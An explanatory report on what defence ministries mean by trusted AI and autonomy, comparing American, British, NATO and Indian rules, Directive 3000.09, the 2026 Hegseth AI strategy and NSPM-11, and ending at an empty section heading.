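# Trust requirements for military AI and how generative AI strains them

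## What do defence strategies mean by trusted AI and autonomy?

Trust requirements for military AI are the conditions a system must meet before a defence ministry lets its forces rely on it. They typically include proof of reliability, protection against attack and a way for a person to stop the system. They apply to software that finds vehicles in drone footage, steers uncrewed boats, predicts engine failures and, more recently, drafts plans and reports. Defence officials in the United States, Britain and Australia have all used the word "trusted" in their strategies for this technology, but they have not always meant the same thing by it.

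"Trusted" can describe a person's attitude or a system's quality. Trust is a person's or an authority's willingness to rely on a system. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance for a stated use, whether or not anybody relies on it. A gunner may fully trust a recognition program that fails in snow, and may switch off a better one because it once raised a false alarm. Officials often write "trusted" where the context calls for "trustworthy". This matters because a good briefing can raise trust without changing the system.

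### The basic terms

Artificial intelligence is the broadest term. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering described it in *USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (2022) as the discipline of extending software to tasks that currently require human intelligence. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which engineers train a model on example data, simulations or experience instead of writing its rules by hand. To build an image classifier, for example, engineers collect thousands of aerial photographs that people have labelled "tank", "truck" or "neither", and adjust the program's internal numbers until its labels match the human ones. The program then assigns one of those three labels to each new photograph, and an examiner can count its mistakes by comparing its labels with the correct ones.

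A generative model produces new text, images or code. Most of those in military offices are large language models, which generate text piece by piece. A staff officer might ask one how much fuel a brigade needs for a 200-kilometre road march, and have it draft the supply paragraph of the order. The reply will be fluent, but some sentences may be right, some wrong and some a matter of judgement, and a second attempt may produce different ones. In *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (Michael, 2026), the US Defense Department's chief technology officer told a House subcommittee that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for such models, to produce a complete operations order for an exercise. He said nine writers finished in six weeks a job that had previously taken six to nine months. His figures cover time and staff, not the accuracy of the order.

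Autonomy is a system's ability to select and carry out actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. An automated machine only repeats a fixed response to a situation its designers foresaw. A drone that flies through ten preset waypoints is automated. A drone that receives only a destination, detects an unexpected radar and computes its own way round has some autonomy. Official titles pair AI with autonomy, but either can exist without the other. A classifier on an analyst's desk, for example, uses AI but takes no action. The research office's 2022 memo also tied autonomy to robots. That wording fits AI agents badly, because they are generative models connected to tools and memory so that they can carry out a task in many steps, often without leaving a computer network. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) found no agreement on what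 "autonomous" covers even for weapons, the oldest part of the subject.

### Four years of an American label

Heidi Shyu, the under secretary who issued the 2022 memo, was using the phrase before the memo existed. In an interview quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Heidi Shyu Highlights DOD's Need for Trusted AI, Machine Learning*, she said that industry was spending billions on machine learning and autonomy, and that the department's task was to "make sure we converge on trusted AI ML, trusted autonomy". This is a buyer's view, in which companies supply the capability and the department makes sure it can be trusted.

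On 1 February 2022 Shyu's office made "Trusted AI and Autonomy" one of 14 critical technology areas. The six-sentence entry defines AI, machine learning and autonomy, but not "trusted". It calls trusted AI and trusted autonomous systems imperative for dominating future conflicts, and ends by promising that the department will focus on "evidence-based AI-assurance" and operational effectiveness. Engineers use "assurance" to mean establishing grounds for confidence, so the promise seems to concern whether systems are trustworthy rather than just whether people trust them. But the office did not specify what the evidence should be about, how much would suffice or who would judge it. It was slightly more specific about ordinary software, which it said teams should design, develop and test using processes that establish confidence in its performance.

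The Department of Defense's *National Defense Science & Technology Strategy 2023* (2023) kept the list, with the same three groups. One held emerging sciences such as quantum physics, and another held defence-specific technologies such as hypersonic missiles. Trusted AI and autonomy was in the third, the "effective adoption areas", where commercial activity was already vibrant, alongside microelectronics and space technology. This placement matters for trust because the department can write its requirements into the design of a missile it commissions, but when it adopts a product made for civilian customers, it has to find out afterwards whether the product can be relied on in war. The 2023 strategy also refers to the country's "most trusted allies", where "trusted" describes relations between governments rather than engineering.

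*The Importance of AI*, an August 2024 press release from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, covers both trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a quality of systems. Its full headline refers to "ensuring trust in autonomous systems", while Kimberly Sablon, the principal director for the technology area, described "trustworthy systems" that withstand manipulation and deception, work in a jungle as well as in a city, and adapt when a commander's intent changes. The only link between these properties and anyone's trust was AI Passport, a framework through which the department, industry and allies could share datasets, models and evaluations. Access to evaluations gives outsiders a basis for judging a system but does not establish which results would be good enough.

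The label lasted until November 2025. In a memo of 13 November, quoted in the University of Arizona's *War Department refocuses on AI, hypersonics and directed energy* (2025), Michael cut the 14 areas to six because the longer list "did not provide the focus" that the threat required. "Applied Artificial Intelligence" became the new AI area. By then the department was also calling itself the Department of War. An official sheet from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering (2025) describes the new area in two sentences about decision superiority and embedding AI in command-and-control systems. The sheet does not contain the word "trusted". On its website, the office gives the area's purpose as an "AI-First" organisation that will revolutionise decision-making and operational efficiency. The new title also omits autonomy, although Michael told Congress that the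 new area for contested logistics would include autonomous delivery.

The new title is not enough to show that the department has stopped caring whether its AI works. Michael said the reason for the change was focus, and the old title had never contained a test that the new one could remove. Still, "Applied" shifts the emphasis to use, which is easy to count. Michael reported more than 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts in the first five months of GenAI.mil. Such figures are at best evidence that people trust a system, in the sense of being willing to rely on it, not that the system is trustworthy.

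The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, supplied much of the missing substance under terms other than "trusted". President Trump used "trusted" for the armed forces, calling them one of the most trusted institutions in American life and attributing that trust to an unbroken chain of command and accountability. For AI, he set out a policy of "assurance", under which national security agencies must ensure that their systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines each of these terms, whereas "trusted" had no definition in 2022. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Steerability means that people can shape a system's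 internal behaviour toward a given set of objectives, and controllability means that they can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Testers can start work from these definitions once someone has specified the required performance and the operating conditions.

The same memorandum also addresses confidence in suppliers. Trump promised personnel "full confidence" that their AI tools would be available when they matter most, and ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system a mission depends on. A model could pass every accuracy test and still fail this condition. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* examines this dependence on companies and how Washington can learn to trust AI that it cannot build. Vinh Nguyen was formerly the first chief responsible AI officer of the National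 Security Agency.

In August 2026 the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) named the field "AI and autonomy" and reserved "trusted" for partners and suppliers. It listed subfields that an official in 2022 might have placed under "trusted AI and autonomy", including "adversarial robustness and AI security" and "interpretability and control". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. The strategy also listed the identification and authentication of autonomous agents, so autonomy now extended beyond robots. Breaking Defense's *New White House strategy clarifies military tech priorities* described the area as less clearly defined than the priorities for undersea warfare and space, and noted that Pentagon usage had ranged from planning software to drone swarms.

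Names have kept changing since. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that the Pentagon's central AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office. The order does not mark a technical milestone, and existing regulations stay the same unless Congress acts. The office had also removed most of its senior positions from its public website. Savan Kong, a former department official, told Vincent that openness about leadership during a transition "builds trust". Kong was talking about trust in an office and the people responsible for its software, which the software's own properties cannot provide.

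### Britain and Australia

British officials applied the word "trusted" to an organisation from the start. In the Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the Ministry of Defence aimed to become, for its size, the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation in its use of AI. It wanted the trust of the public, its partners and its own people. The grounds it gave for that trust were the safety and reliability of its AI systems and a clear commitment to lawful and ethical use.

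That is a fuller answer than Shyu's office gave in the same year, since it identifies who should trust whom and why. But the grounds for trust differ in kind, because test results can support a statement about safety and reliability, while the public will judge a commitment by the ministry's conduct over years. Because the aim is a reputation, the ministry could also miss it for reasons unconnected with any AI system, such as a procurement scandal, or could gain the reputation before its systems justified it.

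Australia's defence strategies of 2024 and 2026 use the phrase "trusted autonomy", which is closer to the American label of 2022 because the thing to trust is the machine. The 2024 strategy listed it as a priority for military innovation, together with hypersonics, directed energy and quantum technology. The phrase doesn't specify who must trust the machine. Suppose a navy wants to send an uncrewed submarine on a month-long patrol, mostly out of radio contact. The commander who authorises the patrol has to know how often such vessels get lost or misidentify a ship. The technicians who launch it care whether it will start its motor while they are standing beside it, and an allied navy in the same waters has other concerns. None of them can correct the submarine during the patrol, so any grounds they have for relying on it must exist before it leaves port.

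### Whose trust, and on what evidence

A year before the American label appeared, David Tate, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, addressed this confusion in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021). Tate argued that it is not useful to speak of trust in AI as a single thing, and rejected the popular idea that developers can "build in" trust. Trust is an attitude held by people, who differ in what they know, want and fear.

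Tate's definition of trustworthiness has three facets. When people use the system correctly, it dependably does well what it is intended to do, and it dependably avoids doing undesirable things. The people meant to work with it will also dependably use it correctly. A system can succeed on one facet and fail on another. A classifier may find every tank in a valley but also label school buses as tanks. A language model may get a brigade's fuel requirement right but add a road closure that does not exist. If a staff officer then copies the model's paragraph into the order without reading it, the third facet has failed as well.

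Tate emphasised this human facet because designers can satisfy the other two and still produce something that people cannot use properly. One of his examples is a self-driving car that requires its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom. People are very bad at watching a machine when that is their only task, so such a car cannot be trustworthy however good its software is. His other example is AI that interprets medical images. In controlled experiments, these systems helped physicians identify cancers. In clinical practice, the same kind of system raised costs without improving detection rates, and in some cases patients did worse. Researchers have attributed the gap to people behaving differently when they know they are in an experiment. For a defence ministry, this means that good results from a supervised trial may not carry over to tired staff in a headquarters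 at night, even if the software is unchanged.

Before anyone fields a system, an authority must also have reason to believe that it is trustworthy. Tate compared this to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. He called a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to permit its use in specified contexts. Justified confidence is confidence no greater than the evidence supports. Assurance therefore depends on whose trust is needed, how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and how much the available evidence justifies in that context.

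The image classifier from the earlier example can be assured for one use but not another, even if the software stays the same. If it sorts archive photographs for an analyst who will look at them anyway, the head of the analysis section can approve it, modest confidence is enough, and a test on other archive photographs is good evidence. If engineers put the same program into a missile's seeker, a far more senior authority must approve it, and the decision requires much greater confidence because an error can kill civilians. The archive test also justifies less confidence in the missile, because the seeker's camera captures images from other angles, in smoke and rain, of vehicles that an enemy has tried to disguise.

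Audiences differ just as much. In 2020, Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz wrote that testing should "build trust" with both the commander and the operator, which Tate reads as two separate needs. The commander needs assurance to decide whether to deploy the system. The operator has to rely on it to the right degree, which also depends on interface design, training and familiarity. The public has a different concern again, and evidence that satisfies it may be useless to an engineer. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That might well reassure a passenger, but it gave a regulator no useful information.

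The airline's publicity also illustrates why defining "trusted" by people's attitudes produces no requirements. If the goal is for people to trust an aircraft, a well-chosen passenger list is a sensible way to achieve it. An engineer told to "make it trusted" cannot tell which component to change, and a tester cannot tell which result would count as a failure. A survey could measure how much operators trust a system, but nobody can say whether the score should be high or low without knowing how well the system performs, because high trust in a poor system is a defect.

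Defining trust by evidence makes clear what has to be done to establish it. Tate's template is a sentence that specifies which stakeholders need what evidence, in support of which argument and claim, at what level of confidence. For the classifier, an approving officer might ask for trials in summer and winter, on vehicles that were absent from the training photographs. The trials would have to show that the program finds at least a stated share of the tanks, that it raises no more than a stated number of false alarms an hour, and that operators with standard training catch most of its errors. Each requirement can be assigned to someone and checked. Tate calls the full set of such arguments an assurance case. The definition also clarifies what "transparency" is for. An explanation from the machine is useful when it helps operators rely on the machine appropriately or gives an authority better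 grounds for confidence, but the same explanation will seldom do both.

The crew's attitude toward the system still matters. Tate cites the slogan "No trust, no use", and a commander gains nothing from a system that the crew switches off. The crew needs calibrated trust, which means relying on the system more when it performs well in the situation at hand and less when it performs badly. Trainers can work toward that, and testers can measure it by checking whether operators accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones.

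Tate was optimistic that existing methods could deliver assured systems, though he expected the usual sequence of separate tests to fail in all but the simplest cases of people working with autonomous machines. He was writing before armed forces gave language models to their staffs, and two phrases in his definition, "intended to do" and "employed correctly", are hard to apply to such models. A tank classifier's intended use can be stated in one sentence. Michael described GenAI.mil as a platform for three million people, who use it for correspondence, software code and "creative solutions to complex operational problems", and no list of intended uses for such a tool could be complete. An authority can still apply the three facets to it, but only to one stated use at a time, because evidence about one use, such as the fuel paragraph, does not cover the others.

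## Which requirements follow from that definition?

In February 2020, before the US Defense Department began to call AI "trusted", the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for it. They apply to both combat systems and office software. The department later built an approach called Responsible AI on these principles. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the purpose of Responsible AI is to ensure that AI systems are safe and trustworthy. The label "trusted" doesn't state which properties an AI system must have, and the five principles are the closest thing the department has to a list of them.

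### Five principles and a plan to apply them

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can act without an operator, states the five principles in one paragraph. Under the "Responsible" principle, personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. If a language model's output includes a nonexistent road closure and a convoy takes a longer route because of it, the officer who signed the order is accountable for the delay. A unit can meet this principle only if it knows who approved a system, who used it, and for what.

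"Equitable" obliges the department to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of one region may mistake another region's farm vehicles for military trucks. A developer could satisfy this principle and still field a biased system, because it requires effort rather than a result. "Traceable" means the relevant personnel understand the technology and how its developers built it, and can audit its methods, data sources and design documents. Engineers who train a classifier in-house can keep every photograph and label, but the company behind a commercial language model holds most of the model's training records, and the department sees only what the company discloses.

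The "reliable" principle is closest to Tate's idea of assurance. It requires that a system have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout its life. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. Those GAO examined included automatic target recognition, which is narrow enough to test directly, and agentic AI, where a single use case may cover many different tasks. A general assistant such as GenAI.mil can therefore meet the principle only for one stated use at a time.

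A "governable" system must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate it when it misbehaves. A drone therefore needs a shutdown command that still works when the radio link is poor. A language model on an office network is easy to switch off, but doing so does not remove a wrong fuel figure that an officer has already copied into an order, so for advisory software, noticing errors matters more than being able to shut the system down.

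No principle comes with a threshold. The department did not specify how much bias is acceptable or how often a reliable system may fail, and no single figure could suit both a photo archive and a missile. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, reaffirmed the principles and added six tenets for putting them into practice. These direct the organisation rather than the machine:

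- *Governance* means clear oversight and accountability, both in each part of the department and across the whole.
- *Warfighter trust* means training for users, along with a testing framework that includes monitoring and user feedback.
- *Product and acquisition life cycle* means managing risk from the first design through purchase and use.
- *Requirements validation* means writing Responsible AI into the formal specifications for new equipment.
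- *Ecosystem* means cooperation with industry, universities and allies.
- *Workforce* means recruiting and educating people who can do all this.

The tenet on warfighter trust covers both meanings of "trusted", with training for the attitude and testing for the quality.

In 2022 the department turned the tenets into a plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, with 64 lines of effort, each tied to a tenet and led by an office. The central AI office writes guidance, while the military services and defense agencies carry out most of the work with their own staff and money. One of the first lines they completed was to appoint or hire Responsible AI leads. An office can finish a task like that without anyone testing a system, so progress on the plan is only indirect evidence of trustworthiness. GAO found problems with staffing and coordination.

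According to GAO's summary, the plan treats these duties as a way to speed up the department's adoption of AI, because Responsible AI builds trust and trust overcomes hesitancy. In 2026, Pentagon leaders took a different view of how safeguards affect the speed of adoption.

### Directive 3000.09

For weapons, the department went further and set conditions, in Directive 3000.09, that a system must meet before its forces may use it. It issued the directive in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The rewrite expanded the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through approval. Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

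The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator sends after six tanks on a ridge is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches a valley for any tank of a given model is autonomous.

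The directive permits both kinds, but it requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every shot. In the valley example, a commander might exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the place and time, checking for civilian vehicles that resemble the target, and limiting how long the missile may search.

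The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate". In a paper for United Nations talks in 2018, US diplomats defended the open wording by arguing that no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. A crew defending a ship against incoming missiles has only seconds, for instance, and requiring approval for each shot could lead to the loss of the ship. The argument is good, but it leaves testers without a pass mark. They can still check the supporting conditions, which are that trained operators must readily understand the controls, see what the system is doing and have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

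The testing rules are more concrete. They require verification and validation, which check that engineers built the system to its specification and that it suits its purpose, as well as test and evaluation under realistic conditions. The results must provide "sufficient confidence" on three points. The weapon must function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else stop or request more input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

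The department defines "minimise" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. The definition does not require the lowest possible risk, which would mean never engaging a target. This is reasonable, because a weapon that never fires is useless, but it leaves the acceptable level to the officials who judge each case.

Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Engineers must check that software changes have not degraded critical safety features, and a new operating state, such as an added search mode, needs testing of its own. Before fielding, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

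Autonomous weapons usually need senior review as well. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. A second review is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testing is planned or complete, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. Both reviews must be repeated if engineers later change the weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

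Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including all semi-autonomous weapons, as well as supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack. These weapons are still subject to the testing rules. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict it is.

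### Where an advisory model falls

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", as well as unarmed platforms and cyberspace capabilities. These exclusions matter more now than in 2012. For example, an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network would be exempt as a cyberspace capability even if it chose its own targets.

Language models that only advise are a harder case. Suppose a model in a headquarters reads a week of intelligence reports and lists ten buildings as probable command posts. An officer picks three, and an artillery battery destroys them. The model's list shaped the use of force by narrowing which buildings the officer considered, but the model controls no weapon. The directive covers software that cues potential targets to an operator or ranks selected ones if that software is part of a weapon system. It can therefore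 cover a ranking function in a drone's control station but not the same function on a headquarters server.

Officials could try to read "weapon system" more broadly, since the department's dictionary includes the related equipment and services that a weapon needs to operate. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes changing the definition openly instead. It argues that the whole AI-enabled kill chain, meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it, should itself count as a weapon system, including the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets. This definition would follow the path of a decision better than the current one does. But as long as an officer still chose each target, the combined system would probably be semi-autonomous, so the model would be subject to the testing and interface rules but not to the senior review.

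NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points to a related gap in the directive, which sets no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive requires rigorous testing of AI inside weapons but leaves the methods to other guidance. That requirement does not cover a planning assistant outside any weapon. The five ethical principles still apply to the assistant, as they do to all the department's AI, but they don't require a review panel or a test.

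### Britain, NATO and India

British rules address AI in general rather than weapons in particular. In June 2022, alongside its AI strategy, the Ministry of Defence published a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which sets out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. In November 2024 it published JSP 936, a Joint Service Publication on dependable AI. This is an internal rulebook with a directive part that staff must follow. JSP 936 makes named senior officers answerable for responsible AI in their organisations. It covers AI systems from planning to retirement, including language models that summarise reports.

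The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education, compares the wording on human control in several of these texts. The British policy of 2022 refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement", while the standard in JSP 936 is "appropriate human oversight". British officials thus faced the same difficulty as their American colleagues and also relied on the word "appropriate" to address it. But the American directive concerns human judgement over the use of force, so it doesn't apply when software only drafts a supply plan, whereas oversight can apply to any output, including that plan.

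NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, adopted in October 2021, are lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. Most have an American counterpart, and NATO's call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" repeats the American wording of 2020 exactly. NATO added lawfulness, but American forces have the same duty under the law of war and the department's other rules. When the allies revised their AI strategy in July 2024, they kept the principles, took account of generative AI and called for shared testing arrangements across the alliance. The principles are a political commitment that each member has to turn into orders for its own forces. NATO has no inspectors to check whether a member's language model meets them.

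Outside the alliance, India's armed forces launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. Its five headings are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The American principles do not include privacy, and none of the Indian headings names human control over force. The framework comes with guidelines for developers and evaluators, so it is more a guide to assessing AI than a rule on when forces may fire. It is advisory and can apply to language models as readily as to sensors.

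The American texts also differ in how binding they are. The five principles are department policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to meet them. The directive binds every part of the department, subject to its exemptions and waivers. The tenets and the pathway assign work to offices. None of these documents is an act of Congress, which became important in January 2026.

### Speed as a requirement

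The Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy on 9 January, a six-page memo in which its secretary, Pete Hegseth, called for an "AI-first" force. Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and six months to produce a first demonstration. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology firms to try new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry works on simulation, Open Arsenal on turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant on deterrence. GenAI.mil is to offer commercial models at all classification levels, and Enterprise Agents automates office work.

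Hegseth supported these projects with money for computing, special hiring powers and a rule that gives offices seven days to justify any refusal to share data. He also required program managers to buy modular systems, so they can replace one component without the original contractor's help.

The memo's central claim about risk is that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and in a bureaucracy it can also mean agreement between offices. If he meant it in the technical sense, he was telling the department to accept models that sometimes behave in unintended ways, whereas the principle "governable" requires the department to detect and avoid the consequences of such behaviour.

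Hegseth attached a deadline to this preference by requiring the central AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The ability to do this becomes a "primary procurement criterion". He said commercial models improve so fast that forces cannot work with versions that are months or years old. A newer model may well be more reliable on average. But test results apply only to the version tested, so the rule leaves at most 30 days to repeat any evaluation before the new version reaches users.

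He also called for a "wartime approach to blockers". His list covers data sharing, authorisations to operate (the security approvals that let software run on military networks), test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring, and ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". That ending makes it more likely that Hegseth counted some testing and certification rules as blockers, and did not just mean obstacles that hold up testing.

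A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the research chief, can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those that do not come from an act of Congress. This appears to cover much of what the department had written about trustworthy AI since 2020. It is less clear whether the board could set aside Directive 3000.09, which allows only the deputy secretary to waive the senior review it requires. The board cannot waive the federal law that requires operational testing of major weapon programmes before full-rate production. But a subscription to a language model is not a major weapon programme, so the requirements for advisory models are easier to waive than those for a new missile.

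The memo redefined Responsible AI under a heading that contrasts "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. He also required models free of vendors' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, and gave the acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, a demand that led to disputes with suppliers. Any account of trustworthiness should include truthfulness, because a model that shades its answers for political reasons is unreliable. But freedom from a vendor's limits determines only what the department may do with a model and has no bearing on how well the model does it.

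Hegseth did not repeal the 2020 principles, and the memo does not name them. He told the central AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with his instructions. In October, GAO still described the principles as the basis of Responsible AI.

### The argument over the memo

In making the department's case, Hegseth argued that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future", that commercial innovation sets its pace and that the faster learner will win. He proposed replacing slow approval with continuous field experimentation, in which operators receive new tools early, report back within days and get corrected versions soon after. He wanted metrics for usage and effect on the mission, and future funding is to depend mainly on them.

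This method could produce useful evidence, because users will find faults that laboratory tests missed, and Tate's example of medical AI shows how far a supervised trial can mislead. The method works best where mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, as when someone rewrites a clumsy letter. In targeting, the first sign of a fault may be a strike on the wrong building, and usage figures would not reveal the fault any sooner.

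Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticised the memo for omitting any mention of ethical use and for casting suspicion on the idea of responsible AI. It warned that the "any lawful use" clause holds AI only to the legal standard for force in general. It also warned that, because Hegseth did not rescind the older policy on human control, commanders might each interpret that policy differently or ignore it. Part of this criticism is inaccurate. The article refers to a standard of "meaningful human control", a phrase from international debate that Directive 3000.09 does not use, and it places responsible AI among the "blockers", although Hegseth dealt with it in a separate passage. The concern about confusion is sounder, because the memo set a deadline for new models but did not indicate which earlier safeguards still had priority.

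The deeper disagreement is about whether safeguards slow adoption. The 2022 pathway argued that assurance would speed it up, because soldiers hesitate to use tools they have no grounds to trust. GAO similarly wrote in October 2026 that responsible development lets forces adopt AI "quickly and confidently". Hegseth gave no figures for the harm from delay or from misaligned models, so his comparison of the two risks is an assertion. The memo applies it to every system, though it may hold for a drafting assistant whose user checks each page without holding for a system that nominates targets.

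### The presidential directive of June 2026

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, signed on 5 June, outranks Hegseth's memo and requires more evidence. Besides the policy of assurance and the four properties it defines, the memorandum ordered "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, working through the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard methods for this work. It also called for an AI test range and a training curriculum for national security staff. These requirements cover all AI that the agencies adopt, including advisory language models that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

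In the same document, Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", but he did not explain what should happen when testing takes longer than the release schedule allows. He also did not set a rule of his own on human judgement over the use of force. He referred to "human oversight" only when he accused competitors of neglecting it. For accountability, his policy relies on commanders and agency heads, who remain responsible for lawful use.

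He ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. Tan still described the update as pending in late July. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified the change by saying that the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25, which NSPM-11 replaced, had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The framework that accompanied the older memorandum in 2024 had banned certain uses of AI. For uses it classed as high-impact, it had required risk assessments, testing and operator training, whether or not the system was a weapon. Trump ordered a new governance policy within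 90 days. Until agencies have one, the general duty to test lacks the detail that the old framework supplied.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the directive only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The directive's enforcement provisions give this criticism some support, because NSPM-11 binds federal agencies but, like most such documents, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

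Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps combat veteran, objected on military grounds. In a 12 June letter that DefenseScoop obtained (*Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. Weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, he argued, and a host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. Gallego also asked what protections would cover targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. His argument holds even if speed is the priority, as it is for Hegseth, because losing bases would cancel any gain in speed.

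Congress could settle part of the dispute by turning policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 10 June with provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI. The provisions emphasise human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. If Congress enacted such provisions, their requirements would be law and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

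### The requirements compared

The evidence column below states what an authority would need to see in practice, since several of the texts do not specify it.

| Requirement | Source | Evidence it calls for | Binding? | Does it reach an advisory language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People remain responsible and use judgement and care | Ethical principles of 2020, restated by the Department of Defense | Records of who approved and used the system | Department policy; a condition for AI in weapons | Yes |
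| Minimised unintended bias | Same principles | Comparison of errors across places, groups or types of object | Same | Yes |
| Traceability | Same principles | Auditable data sources, methods and design documents | Same | Yes, though the vendor holds many of the records |
| Reliability within defined uses | Same principles | Tests for each stated use, repeated over the system's life | Same | Yes, once someone has defined the uses |
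| Governability | Same principles | Demonstrations that people can detect faults and shut the system down | Same | Yes |
| Human judgement over the use of force | Directive 3000.09, Department of Defense | Trials with trained operators, usable controls and doctrine | Yes | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Realistic testing, with further tests after changes | Directive 3000.09 | Performance against an adapting enemy; checks on safety features | Yes | Only as part of a weapon system |
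| Senior review | Directive 3000.09 | Test plans or results, legal review and risk to non-targets | Yes, with exemptions and an urgent-need waiver | No, if an operator selects each target |
| Human oversight and dependable AI | British JSP 936 | Assurance across the life cycle and a named senior officer | Yes, inside the ministry | Yes |
| Six principles of responsible use | NATO, 2021 and 2024 | Left largely to each member | Political commitment | Yes |
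| Five headings for trustworthy AI | Indian framework of 2024 | Evaluation by developers and examiners | Advisory | Yes |
| Latest model within 30 days of release | January memo, Department of War | Date of deployment | Yes, as an order to the central AI office | Yes |
| Objectivity and freedom from vendors' usage limits | January memo | Benchmark scores and contract terms | Yes, as an order on procurement | Yes |
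| Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI | NSPM-11, White House | Testing, evaluation, validation and verification by standard methods | Yes, for agencies; not enforceable in court | Yes |

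## How much can a test prove about a military AI system?

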